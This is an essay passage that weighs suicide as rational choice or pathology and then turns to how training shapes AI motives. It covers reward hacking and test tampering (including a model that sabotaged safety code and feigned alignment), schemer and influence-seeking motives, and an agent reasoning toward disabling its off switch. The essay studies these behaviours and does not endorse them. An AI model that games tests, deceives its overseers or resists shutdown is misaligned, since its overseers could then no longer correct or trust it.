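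The findings on life events suggest that many people who die by suicide are reacting to a recent shock more than carefully forecasting their future. An upsetting event within the past month raised the odds of suicide about tenfold. Someone weighing up the rest of their life might be expected to give a death in the family more weight than conflict with a partner, because the death is permanent and the conflict often passes. But Favril and colleagues found no clear association between bereavement and suicide (the estimate was 1.2, with a range of uncertainty from 0.5 to 3.1). The results varied between the bereavement studies, however, and a quarrel with a partner can also threaten a person's home, money and contact with their children.

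Heritability does little to show whether suicide is pathology or rational choice. Aubin and colleagues cite an estimate that genetic differences account for about 43% of the variation in people's tendency to die by suicide in the populations studied. Genes could have this effect by making people vulnerable to illness. But tastes and attitudes to risk are partly heritable too, so suicide would also run in families if people inherited different values of *b* and then chose rationally.

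### How long the wish lasts

Most people who are stopped from killing themselves do not keep trying until they die, which suggests that suicide does not usually express a stable preference. In 1978, Richard Seiden reported on 515 people who had been stopped from ending their lives at one well-known place between 1937 and 1971. He checked death records and found that about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes.

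In 2002, David Owens and colleagues reviewed 90 studies that followed people after hospital treatment for self-harm. Typically, about 2% had died by suicide within a year and about 7% after more than nine years, so more than nine in ten had not. These rates are still far above those in the general population, so people treated for self-harm need care and close attention for years.

The studies overstate how often people reverse a settled decision to die, because many people who harm themselves never intended to die, and those whom a passer-by stopped may have been less certain than others. Survivors also often get treatment, or find that their families take their troubles more seriously, so some may have kept the same preferences but faced a better future. That would still mean that they had misjudged their future, and that waiting was worth more than they thought.

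National figures avoid some of these problems because they include people who would otherwise have died. In the 1960s and 1970s, a change unrelated to suicide prevention removed a common means of suicide from British homes. Total suicides in England and Wales fell 35%, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicide became more common in most of Europe. In Sri Lanka, the government restricted access to another common means, and the overall suicide rate fell from 57 per 100,000 in 1995 to 17 in 2015. These are comparisons over time rather than experiments, and medical care improved over both periods. But reduced access could not have lowered the totals if everyone who lost access to one means had turned to another.

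A rational-choice model predicts that suicides fall when restrictions make them harder, because people do less of anything that becomes harder. This explanation works for people close to the threshold, like the couples almost undecided about a second child. It is much less convincing for someone who expects decades of life worse than death, since a delay or extra difficulty is trivial by comparison. For restrictions to prevent a third of all suicides, either a great many people must have been nearly indifferent between living and dying, or the wish to die must often have passed before they could act on it. The follow-up studies make the second explanation more likely. The passing of the wish is also why time with a friend, a doctor or a crisis line can save someone whose circumstances have not changed.

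The transience of suicidal wishes is strong evidence against a stable preference for death, but it doesn't prove pathology. A healthy person can be furious in the evening and calm by morning, and would be foolish to make an irreversible decision while angry.

### What counts as a malfunction

Calling a suicide pathological requires knowing which mechanism failed and what it was supposed to do. Jerome Wakefield proposed in 1992 that a disorder is a *harmful dysfunction*, meaning that a mechanism inside the person is failing to perform a function for which natural selection shaped it, and that the failure harms the person by the standards of their society. A man's inability to read is a problem whatever its cause, but it is a disorder if it comes from brain damage and not if nobody taught him.

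On this account, a psychiatric diagnosis isn't enough to show a disorder, because psychiatrists diagnose mainly by counting symptoms. A widow who sleeps badly, loses weight and takes no pleasure in anything may have enough symptoms for a diagnosis of depression, though her capacity for grief is working normally. Aubin and colleagues list several ways low mood might have helped our ancestors, such as by making them give up an unreachable goal or avoid a hopeless challenge to someone more powerful. Some of the 71.1% may therefore have had no disorder in Wakefield's sense, while others had a severe illness.

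His account also allows for suicides that are neither pathological nor rational. If Humphrey is right that suicide is a by-product of pain and foresight, both capacities could be working properly when a person dies, even if the person reasoned badly by treating a temporary pain as permanent. Aubin and colleagues describe some suicides as by-products of "evolved mechanisms that malfunction", but Wakefield would distinguish by-products from malfunctions. They also suggest that impulsive suicides among men are by-products of risk-taking. A readiness to take risks may have increased men's fitness on average, and it doesn't malfunction each time a risk ends badly.

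Critics of Wakefield point out that nobody knows exactly what most mental mechanisms were selected to do. Reading is too recent to have an evolved function, yet nearly everyone counts severe dyslexia as a disorder. He can reply that dyslexia involves a fault in older mechanisms that reading depends on, such as those for processing speech. This is reasonable, but it means that a psychiatrist would often have to guess what a mechanism evolved to do in order to decide whether a patient is ill. For suicide, the psychiatrist would have to guess about whatever normally keeps people attached to life, and biologists don't agree on whether that is a single mechanism, many, or something that culture largely supplies.

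Wakefield's definition implies that minds that did not evolve can malfunction only relative to their design or training, because they have no evolved functions. A calculator that gives five as the sum of two and two has malfunctioned because its maker meant it to add. The standard is less clear for a learned mind, since what the developers intended may differ from what the training strengthened, and the same behaviour could be a failure by one standard and a success by the other. An artificial agent that caused its own end would not be malfunctioning unless its design or training was supposed to keep it running. In a human, by contrast, the loss of any wish to live is at least a reason to look for something wrong, because selection gave almost everyone that wish.

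### Telling a choice from a malfunction

Researchers can rarely observe a failed mechanism directly, so they have to judge by behaviour. A rational choice should change when the person learns that the payoffs have changed. If a patient wants to die because of pain, effective pain relief or credible news of a better treatment should weaken the wish. A heart attack doesn't stop when the patient is promised a reward. *Sensitivity to payoffs* isn't conclusive evidence of rational choice, since people with an addiction also buy less when prices rise, though many of them would call their habit an illness. Insensitivity is more informative. If someone says they want to die because of debt, and the wish is just as strong after the debt has gone, the debt was probably not what sustained it.

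The payoffs must also be the ones the person claims to care about. Suicide fell after restrictions, which shows that behaviour responded to difficulty but not that anyone had weighed their remaining years. Better evidence would come from changes that affect only those years, such as a lasting rise in income for some families and not others.

*Stability over time* is easier to check, and most suicidal crises lack it. The Monday peak, the tenfold odds after a recent upset and the long survival of most people who were stopped from killing themselves all suggest that these states come and go. A settled preference should last through good and bad days, and through sleep, sobriety and company. Requiring people to ask more than once, as Oregon does, tests for this. But a wish can last because the illness behind it lasts. Someone with untreated depression may hold the same false belief about the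 future for years.

For that reason it also helps to check *consistency across contexts*, or whether the values that supposedly justify the choice show up in the person's other decisions. A woman with a terminal illness who cares more about comfort than about living longer might already have refused a gruelling treatment and a risky operation. If she repeats her request to die for months, and withdraws it when a new drug controls her pain, she meets all three criteria. A student who wants to die in the week after a breakup, and who has just signed up for a course that starts next autumn, meets hardly any of them, and he will very probably be glad later that someone kept him safe.

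The hardest cases fall between pathology and rational choice. A man might say every day for three years that he is a burden to his family, and organize his life around that belief. He would pass the tests of stability and consistency. But suppose his family truthfully tell him that they want him with them, his doctor finds a treatment that often works, and neither changes what he expects. His decision to end his life would follow from his beliefs, and the fault would lie in whatever keeps those beliefs from responding to evidence.

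## What training selects for in an AI system

A language model did not evolve by natural selection, so any goals it has must come mostly from its training. It first learns to predict human text, and may pick up human-sounding drives from it. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning. Training therefore seems to shape a learned mind much as natural selection shaped animals. Both processes keep whatever does well by some measure, and the resulting mind does not need to know what that measure is.

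### Comparing the two processes

In a simple case the resemblance is exact. Suppose an agent takes action *i* with probability *pᵢ* and receives a reward *rᵢ* between 0 and 1. A basic learning rule then multiplies the probability of every other action by 1 − η*rᵢ*, where η is a small step size, and gives action *i* whatever the others lose. On average, the probability of each action changes by

η*pᵢ*(*rᵢ* − *r̄*),

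where *r̄* is the agent's average reward. If two actions are equally likely, their rewards are 1 and 0.5, and η is 0.1, the better action's probability rises from 50% to 51.25%. Now let *pᵢ* be the share of an asexual population that carries variant *i*, and replace reward with fitness. Apart from the scaling factor, the same expression gives the variant's spread in one generation. Westerdale (2024), in *Learning Resembles Evolution even when using Temporal Difference*, finds that a single formula covers strings of actions in time and strings of genes in space for a broad class of learning systems.

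The formula describes which behaviour becomes more common but does not identify the motives behind it, as was true of Grafen's result for animals. Language model training also differs from this simple case, and its two phases differ from each other.

| | Natural selection | Predicting text | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genomes in a population | Very little, since there is one network | One network's attempts at the same task |
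| What the process scores | A whole life, by its offspring | Each predicted word | A finished attempt, or parts of it |
| What changes | How common each gene is | The network's weights | The network's weights |
| What one score reveals | Little about which genes helped | Which word was right | Often only pass or fail |

If a model chooses from a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments, learning which one came next can provide up to log₂ 100,000, or about 17, bits of information. It usually provides far fewer, because the model could already make a good guess. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail mark provides at most one bit, even if the attempt ran to thousands of words. Reinforcement learning is closer to evolution in this respect, since an animal's death without offspring doesn't show which of its genes was responsible.

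Giving a long attempt a single score can also strengthen behaviour that didn't contribute to success. Suppose a coding agent praises its own work at the end of an attempt that passes. Training will then make both the good code and the praise slightly more likely. Over many attempts these chance effects tend to cancel out, but they won't if the praise usually accompanies success. Genes can spread in a similar way when they sit close to a useful gene on the same chromosome.

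However, reinforcement learning uses its one bit far more efficiently, because gradient descent adjusts billions of weights at once, while natural selection depends on useful mutations arising. Training also preserves what the network has learned, because the developer releases copies of the trained weights, whereas children have to learn most of their parents' knowledge from scratch.

### Is training more like evolution or like growing up?

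Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution is a poor guide to AI because it shaped minds only indirectly. (The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities increase suddenly and its good behaviour fails to keep up.) Natural selection acted on genomes, the genomes built brains that could learn, and each brain then learned from its own experience what to do and what to care about. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the network that makes the decisions.

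Pope estimates that if a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Death then erases nearly all of them, and natural selection makes one small adjustment to the species' genes. AI developers have little reason to work this way. They put most of their computing power into training one large network rather than breeding and deleting millions of learners. Pope mentions one method that put a learner inside another learner, with 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner one. Other researchers later got about the same performance with almost none of the inner computation.

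If Pope is right, AI training is more like a person's upbringing than like the evolution of the species. He also argues that contraception and other ways in which modern people depart from fitness don't show what happens when a mind with settled goals enters a new environment. A woman in Seoul, for example, learned from scratch in the city rather than first being trained on the savannah, so he regards ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs.

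This argument is convincing for goals that people learn, but less so for the inherited mechanisms that guide learning. Selection established the taste for sugar in one environment, and that taste now operates in another. A similar mismatch could arise if developers used a scoring procedure that worked well for one kind of task on a different kind.

Steven Byrnes shares many of Pope's doubts but thinks the right comparison depends on how developers build the system. His *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) gives three conditions for the comparison with evolution. An automated search must produce the mind, the search must do most of the design, and the finished mind must be able to think without the search still running. Humans meet the third condition, since a person can think through a hard question without any further evolution.

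Byrnes expected the most capable systems to fail at least one of these conditions. He prefers to compare evolution with the engineers, the genome with the code they write, childhood with training, and an adult with the trained system.

Today's language models fit neither picture perfectly. Engineers write the learning procedure, but a trained model can learn a new task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. To that extent, training has built a learner, as evolution did. A system that kept updating its weights while it worked would be more like a growing person, and its goals could keep changing after release.

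Some researchers train networks with genetic algorithms, which closely resemble natural selection. They test a population of networks, copy the best ones with random changes, and repeat. Midler and Vazquez (2026) note that these methods can learn complex tasks about as well as gradient descent, and distinguish them from a model of evolution in which selection sets only a network's starting point and learning determines the rest. Pope's objection is much weaker against genetic algorithms, because they select directly on the finished decision-maker.

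### A designer who returns after 100,000 years

Byrnes's *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) also tells a story that keeps the worrying part of the evolution analogy but leaves out evolution. A demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high inclusive fitness. She cannot make fitness their goal, so she gives them an aversion to injury, a liking for sweet food, curiosity and other drives that work well in Africa at the time. When she returns in 2025, she finds people eating ice cream, exploring imaginary worlds in video games, and taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them.

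Ev's drives still work as she designed them, but she could hardly have predicted what people would do with them after inventing so many new options. Pope's objection to evolution's indirect search doesn't apply to her, because she designs the learner herself. A developer who writes a reward function and lets a powerful system learn from it is in much the same position. Byrnes accepts one large difference, that developers can watch and correct the system, whereas Ev was away the whole time. How much this helps depends on whether people can still understand what the system is doing.

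Pope holds that we should stop citing evolution in forecasts of AI progress altogether once we know why human abilities grew so suddenly and know that AI development lacks that cause. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out almost every historical comparison. A commenter on the *Response* defends Pope, arguing that evolution and AI development may share some causes, but that those causes play different roles in each.

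Others doubt Pope's explanation that human abilities took off when culture allowed knowledge to survive the people who discovered it. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls part of this account misleading. A commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* points out that other animals also learn from their parents, yet they haven't built civilisations. Pope replies that other animals give each generation a fixed head start, whereas human knowledge accumulates. He may well be right, but this part of the dispute is about how fast abilities grow and settles little about goals.

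In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith separates two ways training could go wrong. Developers could score systems on the wrong thing, or they could score the right thing and get a system that does well for some reason other than wanting it. He illustrates the second problem with evolution, which selected for reproductive success and produced people who care about many other things. The example shows that selecting minds by a standard doesn't guarantee they will want to meet it, but it leaves open how often this mismatch will occur in AI systems and what they will want instead.

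*The Evolution Argument Sucks* criticises a stronger argument, which holds that evolution is like a loss function, that humans don't want to minimise that loss, and that AIs therefore will not want to minimise theirs. The essay objects that evolution has no goals, but this does little to weaken the argument, which needs only a quantity that selection favoured. A bigger problem is that the argument concludes that AIs *will not* want what their training measured, when one example can show only that a mind *need not* want it.

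AI systems may be more likely than humans to make their selection criterion a goal. No ancestral human had the concept of inclusive fitness, so selection could not favour people who made it their goal. A language model has typically been trained on a great deal of text about rewards, tests and graders before its reinforcement learning begins. If it sometimes reasons about how a grader will mark its work, and that reasoning improves its marks, training can strengthen the tendency.

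### Reward is not necessarily the target

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner disputed the common description of reinforcement learning as training a system to want reward. A language model usually doesn't perceive its reward, unlike a dog that sees and tastes the biscuit it gets for sitting. The reward is a number that the training program uses to strengthen whatever computation led to the rewarded behaviour. That computation might have been about the user's request, the rules of Python or almost anything else.

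Byrnes gives a human example. He knows that cocaine would strongly activate his brain's reward system, but he doesn't want any. Since he hasn't been taking it, the reward has had no chance to strengthen the habit. Rewards shaped much of what he does want, but it would be wrong to predict that he would seek the largest reward available.

Turner limits his argument to methods that strengthen behaviour after the fact. A program such as AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, searches through possible continuations and evaluates them by whether they lead to a win, so it does choose moves for the sake of the outcome that its training rewarded. Turner's title is also stronger than his argument needs, since a language model could come to want reward if thoughts about reward had repeatedly helped it to get more.

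An experiment from the same year shows how a system can do well in training without acquiring the goal its developers intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

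This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them as if it had a goal its developers didn't intend. In training, "reach the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour, so the reward could not favour one over the other. When the researchers moved the coin in a few per cent of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. This fix was easy because they knew which two goals to separate. The agent was a small network with no language and probably no concept of a goal, so the experiment is better evidence about what rewards fail to determine than about a modern language model's goals.

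### Reading motives off a causal graph

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that studies risks from AI, proposed the *behavioural selection model* as a way to work out which motivations training could favour. They draw a graph of the consequences that a pattern of thought can have through the actions it causes. For a coding agent whose reward combines the tests it passes with a grader's score, a simplified graph runs as follows:

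pattern of thought → actions → tests passed and grader's score → reward → selection → influence in deployment → later consequences

*Deployment* is the period when people use the system for real work. The *behavioural fitness* of a motivation is how much influence it gains over the deployed system through the behaviour it causes. To find it, one picks an outcome in the graph, imagines a pattern of thought that chooses actions to bring about that outcome, and follows the arrows to see how much influence that pattern would gain.

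Suppose one of the tests is faulty and rejects correct code. The agent could write code that works correctly except in the case that test checks, where it returns whatever the test expects. Suppose also that the grader reads the agent's explanation and doesn't notice the trick.

| What the agent does | Tests passed | Grader's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes correct code and reports the faulty test | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
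| Tricks the faulty test and explains its work attractively | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Tricks the faulty test and explains nothing | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

An agent that wants only to give the user what they asked for writes the correct code and earns 1.7. An agent that cares only about passing tests has no reason to include the attractive explanation, so it will sometimes earn only 1.4. Training strengthens both motivations less than it does any motivation that reliably earns 1.9. So with a flawed scoring procedure, the motivation the developers intended is not the fittest.

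Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds of motivation that could be fully fit. *Fitness-seekers* want to be selected, or want something close to selection, such as reward. *Schemers* want influence as a means to some later goal, which could be almost anything. *Kludges* are collections of narrower drives that together happen to produce the best-rewarded behaviour. In this example, a kludge might combine a drive to make tests pass with a drive to write explanations that graders like.

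All three would trick the test and explain the work attractively, so the developers could not tell them apart by their rewards, even though they could behave very differently later.

| Situation after training | Reward-seeker | Schemer | Kludge |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can edit its own score | Edits it | Leaves it alone if editing would expose it | May have no drive that applies |
| A user wants code, with no tests and no grader | May act as if a score were still coming | Works well while this keeps it in use | May add needless tests and pleasing remarks |
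| It helps to train its successor | Cares only if this affects its own reward | Tries to pass on its goal | Treats this like any other coding task |

These are idealised cases, and a real system could mix them. They also differ in whether the system would care about its own future. An agent that wants a high reward on its present task has no reason to mind if its developers retire it afterwards. A schemer would usually mind, because it could no longer pursue its later goal, unless it expected a successor to pursue that goal.

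### Which of the fit motivations would appear?

All three families score equally well, so something else must determine which one training produces. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that simplicity may favour the first two, because every task can strengthen a single goal that applies everywhere. A schemer also has to keep track of why it is seeking selection and check whether another plan would serve its later goal better. If training never calls on this extra reasoning, the system might lose it and come to want selection for its own sake.

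This argument is plausible but far from conclusive. Unused reasoning doesn't lower the system's reward, so gradient descent may do little to preserve or remove it. The reasoning could then drift, much as the inherited goals of Ackley and Littman's creatures could drift once good behaviour was innate. A schemer might also use the reasoning constantly, if it often has to decide whether following instructions still serves its plans.

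Redwood Research describes several kinds of fitness-seeker. A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants a high reward for the whole set of actions that developers score together. A *return-on-the-action seeker* cares only about the quantity that training uses to strengthen its present action. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, that quantity is the action's *return*, the discounted sum of the rewards from that step onwards. If a single reward comes at the end, without discounting, every action has the same return and the two seekers behave identically. If developers reward different steps separately, raising one action's return can conflict with what is best for the rest of the episode.

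A *deployment influence-seeker* wants to be the system that does the work after training, even if it must give up some reward to get there. Because of technical details, training doesn't always select the behavior with the highest expected reward. Some training methods cap how much a single update can change the probability of an action, often at about 20%. Suppose one strategy always earns a reward of 9 and another has a one-in-ten chance of earning 100. The gamble has the higher expected reward, 10 against 9. But if a reward of 9 is enough to reach the cap, training strengthens the safe strategy every time and the gamble only one time in ten. A deployment influence-seeker would therefore choose the safe strategy, even though a system that wanted reward would choose the gamble.

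Developers can also test whether a system is a reward-seeker or an influence-seeker. In what Redwood Research calls an *honest test*, they put the system in an isolated environment, tell it truthfully that it controls its own training there, and see what it does. A reward-seeker that believed them would set its reward to the maximum, even if it knew they would not release it afterwards. An influence-seeker would behave well because it wants to be released. The test therefore works best on reward-seekers, the less worrying of the two, and only if the system trusts its developers.

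Repeated testing is a form of selection. If developers discard or retrain every system that seeks reward, the survivors may be well-behaved, or they may be influence-seekers and schemers that can recognise a test. Good behaviour therefore becomes weaker evidence of good motives once developers have selected for it. Redwood Research thinks competition could tempt a company to keep discarding and retraining systems until the warning signs disappear, but also considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise at all.

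### What the model leaves out

The behavioural selection model predicts what training strengthens, but it leaves out the possibility that a system able to reason about its goals might change them. Mallen acknowledged this in a later clarification and added that reflection might turn out to be the main cause of AI motivations. He also compared AI systems with people, whose motives depend heavily on culture as well as on inherited drives. He expects AI systems' motivations to evolve during deployment once the systems can remember more, communicate with one another and keep learning. When he wrote the clarification, he thought they still lost coherence too easily over very long tasks for their motivations to have evolved much in this way.

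Fitness-seeking goals may be especially unstable. A system that wants a high reward now has little reason to ensure that it will still want reward next month. Even a weak long-term goal would give it a reason to shape what it will want later, so Redwood Research thinks the long-term goal might come to dominate. The meaning of "reward" also becomes unclear outside training. A system with full control over its own scoring could give itself any score, and it would have to decide what, if anything, it had wanted the score for.

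An influence-seeker might change simply because it has secured a place in deployment. It can then gain little more influence in the near future, so even a slight concern for the distant future could begin to guide its choices. These are conjectures about systems that may never exist in such a pure form. Reflection could also improve a system's motives. For example, a system with some regard for its users might, on reflection, reject its habit of gaming tests.

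### Evidence from systems that cheat

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, as the coding agent did with the faulty test. By itself, it reveals little about motives, since all three fully fit families would produce it. A system's behavior in other situations is more informative.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave a model documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the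 time. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear better behaved than it was.

A kludge with a narrow drive to trick tests would not obviously do either of these things. Training seems to have strengthened something broader, perhaps the model's conception of itself as the kind of system that cheats and deceives. The researchers tested a version of this idea by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. It still cheated almost every time it could, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Two models could therefore earn their rewards through nearly the same behaviour and still turn out very differently, which is the central claim of the behavioural selection model.

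The researchers chose tasks they knew were vulnerable and supplied the information about cheating, so the experiment shows that cheating can lead to other misconduct, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. Imitation of human text also explains the result at least as well as a desire for selection does, because a model that has read many stories about cheats may expect a cheat to lie and sabotage too. A model that sought only reward would have had no reason to sabotage the code unless it expected this to raise its reward.

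Released models also cheat. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, describes how OpenAI's model o3 cheated on programming and research tasks. When asked to speed up a program, o3 found and returned the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed, and interfered with the measurement of its running time. It cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, but in under 1% at a broader set. METR suggested that the rate may have been higher in the first set because models could see the scoring code.

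We would expect a reward-seeker to take an interest in the scorer, since knowing how a score arises helps to raise it, but a kludge could behave the same way. If training had often rewarded a model for finding out how a task was marked, it might keep investigating scorers out of habit, as people keep eating sugar. A better test would be to see whether such a model still looks for the scorer when it knows that no score is coming.

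## When an agent's objective favours survival and when it favours its own end

An agent that acts on expected value will keep running if it expects more value from continuing than from stopping. Hamermesh and Soss applied much the same rule to people, but they had to add a taste for living, which may come partly from natural selection. An artificial agent may have no such taste. To predict whether it will resist an off switch, we need to know what it values and what it expects to happen if it continues or stops, but not its ancestry.

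If Bostrom's sand-counter counts a million grains a day and nobody would continue the count without it, it has a strong reason to keep running. If its owners plan to replace it with a machine that counts two million a day, it should welcome the replacement, provided it wants the sand counted and doesn't mind who counts it. If it wants to do the counting itself, it should object. Its owners might not find out which goal it has until the new machine arrives.

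### Why survival helps with so many goals

In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would probably have basic drives, including self-preservation, unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom developed this into the *instrumental convergence thesis*. It holds that some things, such as survival and resources, would help an agent achieve its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge, and the argument requires only that the agent plan.

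Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, summarised the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot delivers coffee successfully 95% of the time if left alone, but there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. Disabling the switch would raise this to 95%. If the robot values only the coffee, and disabling the switch has no drawback, it will disable the switch. But if avoiding defiance of its owner mattered to it even a fifth as much as delivering the coffee, it would leave the switch alone, because a gain of 9.5 percentage points would be too small to outweigh the defiance.

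Bostrom considers it more fundamental for an agent to keep its final goals than to survive. If a program has many copies and loses one, the others can still pursue its goal, but if someone changes the goal in every copy, none will pursue the old one. He allows for exceptions, such as that an agent might adopt keeping promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it enough to trade with it.

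Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires an agent to protect its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), argue that it doesn't. If they are right, an agent could let its developers rewrite its goals without making any mistake in reasoning about means and ends. This would remove one reason to resist shutdown, but an agent that kept its goal could still have a reason to survive to achieve it.

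### Is the desire to live a product of evolution?

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that intelligence doesn't by itself create a desire to survive or dominate. In their view, animals have such desires because natural selection favoured them, and AI systems have no comparable history.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who wrote the Human Progress essay about HAL 9000, makes a similar argument in *What Does AI Want?*. He thinks people use the word "goal" for two different things. In his view, evolved creatures have bundles of drives that persist across situations and belong to a self that wants to go on existing, while a digital system has narrow, short-lived, context-dependent targets. He also points out that a single AI "system" may consist of dozens of models that start up for a brief task and then stop, so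 there may be no lasting agent to preserve.

The claim about ancestry doesn't answer the instrumental argument, since even without ancestors, Russell's robot could work out that it cannot deliver coffee when it is off. Boudry's claim about how goals are structured is more relevant, because the instrumental argument is much weaker for an agent whose goal applies only while it is running. In a public exchange with Russell, LeCun made the related point that the robot no longer has a reason to preserve itself once it has brought the coffee. That limits how long the robot would resist being switched off, but it could still resist until it delivers the coffee.

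Whether AI systems keep having short-lived goals depends on what people build. One reader replied to Boudry that AI agents already pursue goals over short periods, and that these periods are quickly getting longer. A company that wants an agent to run a project for months will presumably want it to remember the project and recover from interruptions. Boudry accepts that natural selection in the wild could eventually produce AI systems with a survival instinct, but he doesn't think greater intelligence alone would do so.

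The computer scientist Aapo Hyvärinen presents both sides of this dispute in *Suffering due to self-needs*, a chapter about the computational origins of suffering. He points out that the instrumental argument reverses the order seen in animals, where self-protection came long before sophisticated intelligence. Even the simplest organisms have behaviours that protect them, but a machine that reasoned its way to self-preservation would first need intelligence, including a model of the world in which a car could hit it and an understanding of what would follow.

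An agent can also avoid death without understanding it. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) cites an experiment by Yuri Burda and colleagues in which game-playing agents received rewards for curiosity. Dying only returned them to the start of the game, but they learned to avoid it because the start had become too familiar to be interesting. The agents had neither evolved ancestors nor a goal of survival, and they acted as if they wanted to live because staying alive in those games led to new things to see.

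### How far the argument reaches

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent if we knew nothing about its desires. He distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his ends, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take too much time for a small chance of success. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and gather resources, since that would delay the delivery.

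Gallow represents an agent's desires as a number for each way the world could turn out, and supposes that chance determines the numbers. For any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many sets of desires favour each action over the other. He concludes that we should not think such an agent more likely than not to choose whatever promotes its survival.

He does find that the agent's choices would have some biases, including one towards actions that leave less to chance. Suppose one action leads to a single known outcome, while two others each lead to one of two outcomes with equal probability. If the values of all five outcomes are independent draws from the same bell curve, the predictable action is best about 37% of the time and each gamble about 32%. The gambles are best less often because averaging two random values makes an extreme result less likely, and the best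 action usually has an extreme value.

Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving desires, as Bostrom expected, and one towards actions that allow more choices later. The second bias can favour survival. If shutdown leads to one outcome, and staying on lets the agent choose between two others, the best of the three requires staying on two times out of three. But an agent could also survive without keeping its options open, as it would in a locked room with nothing to choose between.

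Real goals are unlikely to be this random. An agent that values counting a thousand grains of sand will probably value counting a thousand and one about as much, and developers train systems for particular jobs. Gallow sets aside the effect of training to test the argument on its own terms. His results therefore show that ignorance about an agent's goals is a poor basis for predicting that it will want to survive, though the agents people actually build may still want to.

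Another objection comes from *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, where Sharadin argues that Bostrom's reasoning requires an account of what it means for survival to "promote" a goal. One natural account is that survival promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but whether it does depends on the alternative. The sand-counter's survival makes a complete count more likely than if nothing replaced it, but less likely than if the faster machine did.

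### What a request to stop tells the agent

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines whether such arguments support the fear that people could not switch off an AI system that was about to cause a catastrophe. He points out that an agent may have several final goals. Staying on might help an assistant finish a report, but if its user had told it to stop, staying on would conflict with its goal of respecting the user's wishes. To predict whether it would resist shutdown, we would need to know how much weight it gave each goal. An existential catastrophe would also ruin much that an agent might care about.

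Thorstad discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can stop its shutdown button from being pressed, leave the button alone, or press it. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will stop the button from being pressed, and one that prefers what it expects to happen after shutdown will press it. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, apart from the consequences of doing so.

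Thorstad replies that people would normally ask the agent to shut down, and that their request is evidence that staying on is dangerous. Suppose an agent values its remaining work at 10, a catastrophe at −1,000, and being off at zero. If it thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, staying on is worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000, or about 9. If an urgent request from its operators raises its estimate to 5%, staying on is worth −40.5, and it should shut down, as it should at any estimate above about 1%. The agent might also prefer to comply when asked, just as Thorstad's dog drops something he has found in the street when told to, even though he would rather eat it.

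This reply works for an agent that cares about the catastrophe or about human wishes. For a system that pursues only high reward, the same request might just be evidence that it is about to lose some. Thorstad accepts that agents could be unconcerned with human preferences, but says that anyone who relies on this has to defend that assumption. He is right, but his argument doesn't show that trained systems will have the concern he describes.

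He also criticises a result by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár about agents in unfamiliar situations. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in training. A learned reward function might give 1 for being off and 0.5 for a room to which the agent can keep returning. Swapping these two numbers doesn't change behaviour in training, because the agent never met either situation there. If the agent cares enough about the distant future, the swapped version makes shutdown a mistake. More such rooms allow more swaps, so only a small share of the reward functions favour shutdown.

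Thorstad objects that learned behaviour carries over to similar situations. A person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes doesn't have even odds of stealing an unattended albino snake. He is right that even odds are implausible for modern systems. But the coin-seeking agent that ran to the end of the level shows that learned behaviour can also carry over wrongly, so we cannot assume without testing that good behaviour will extend to shutdown.

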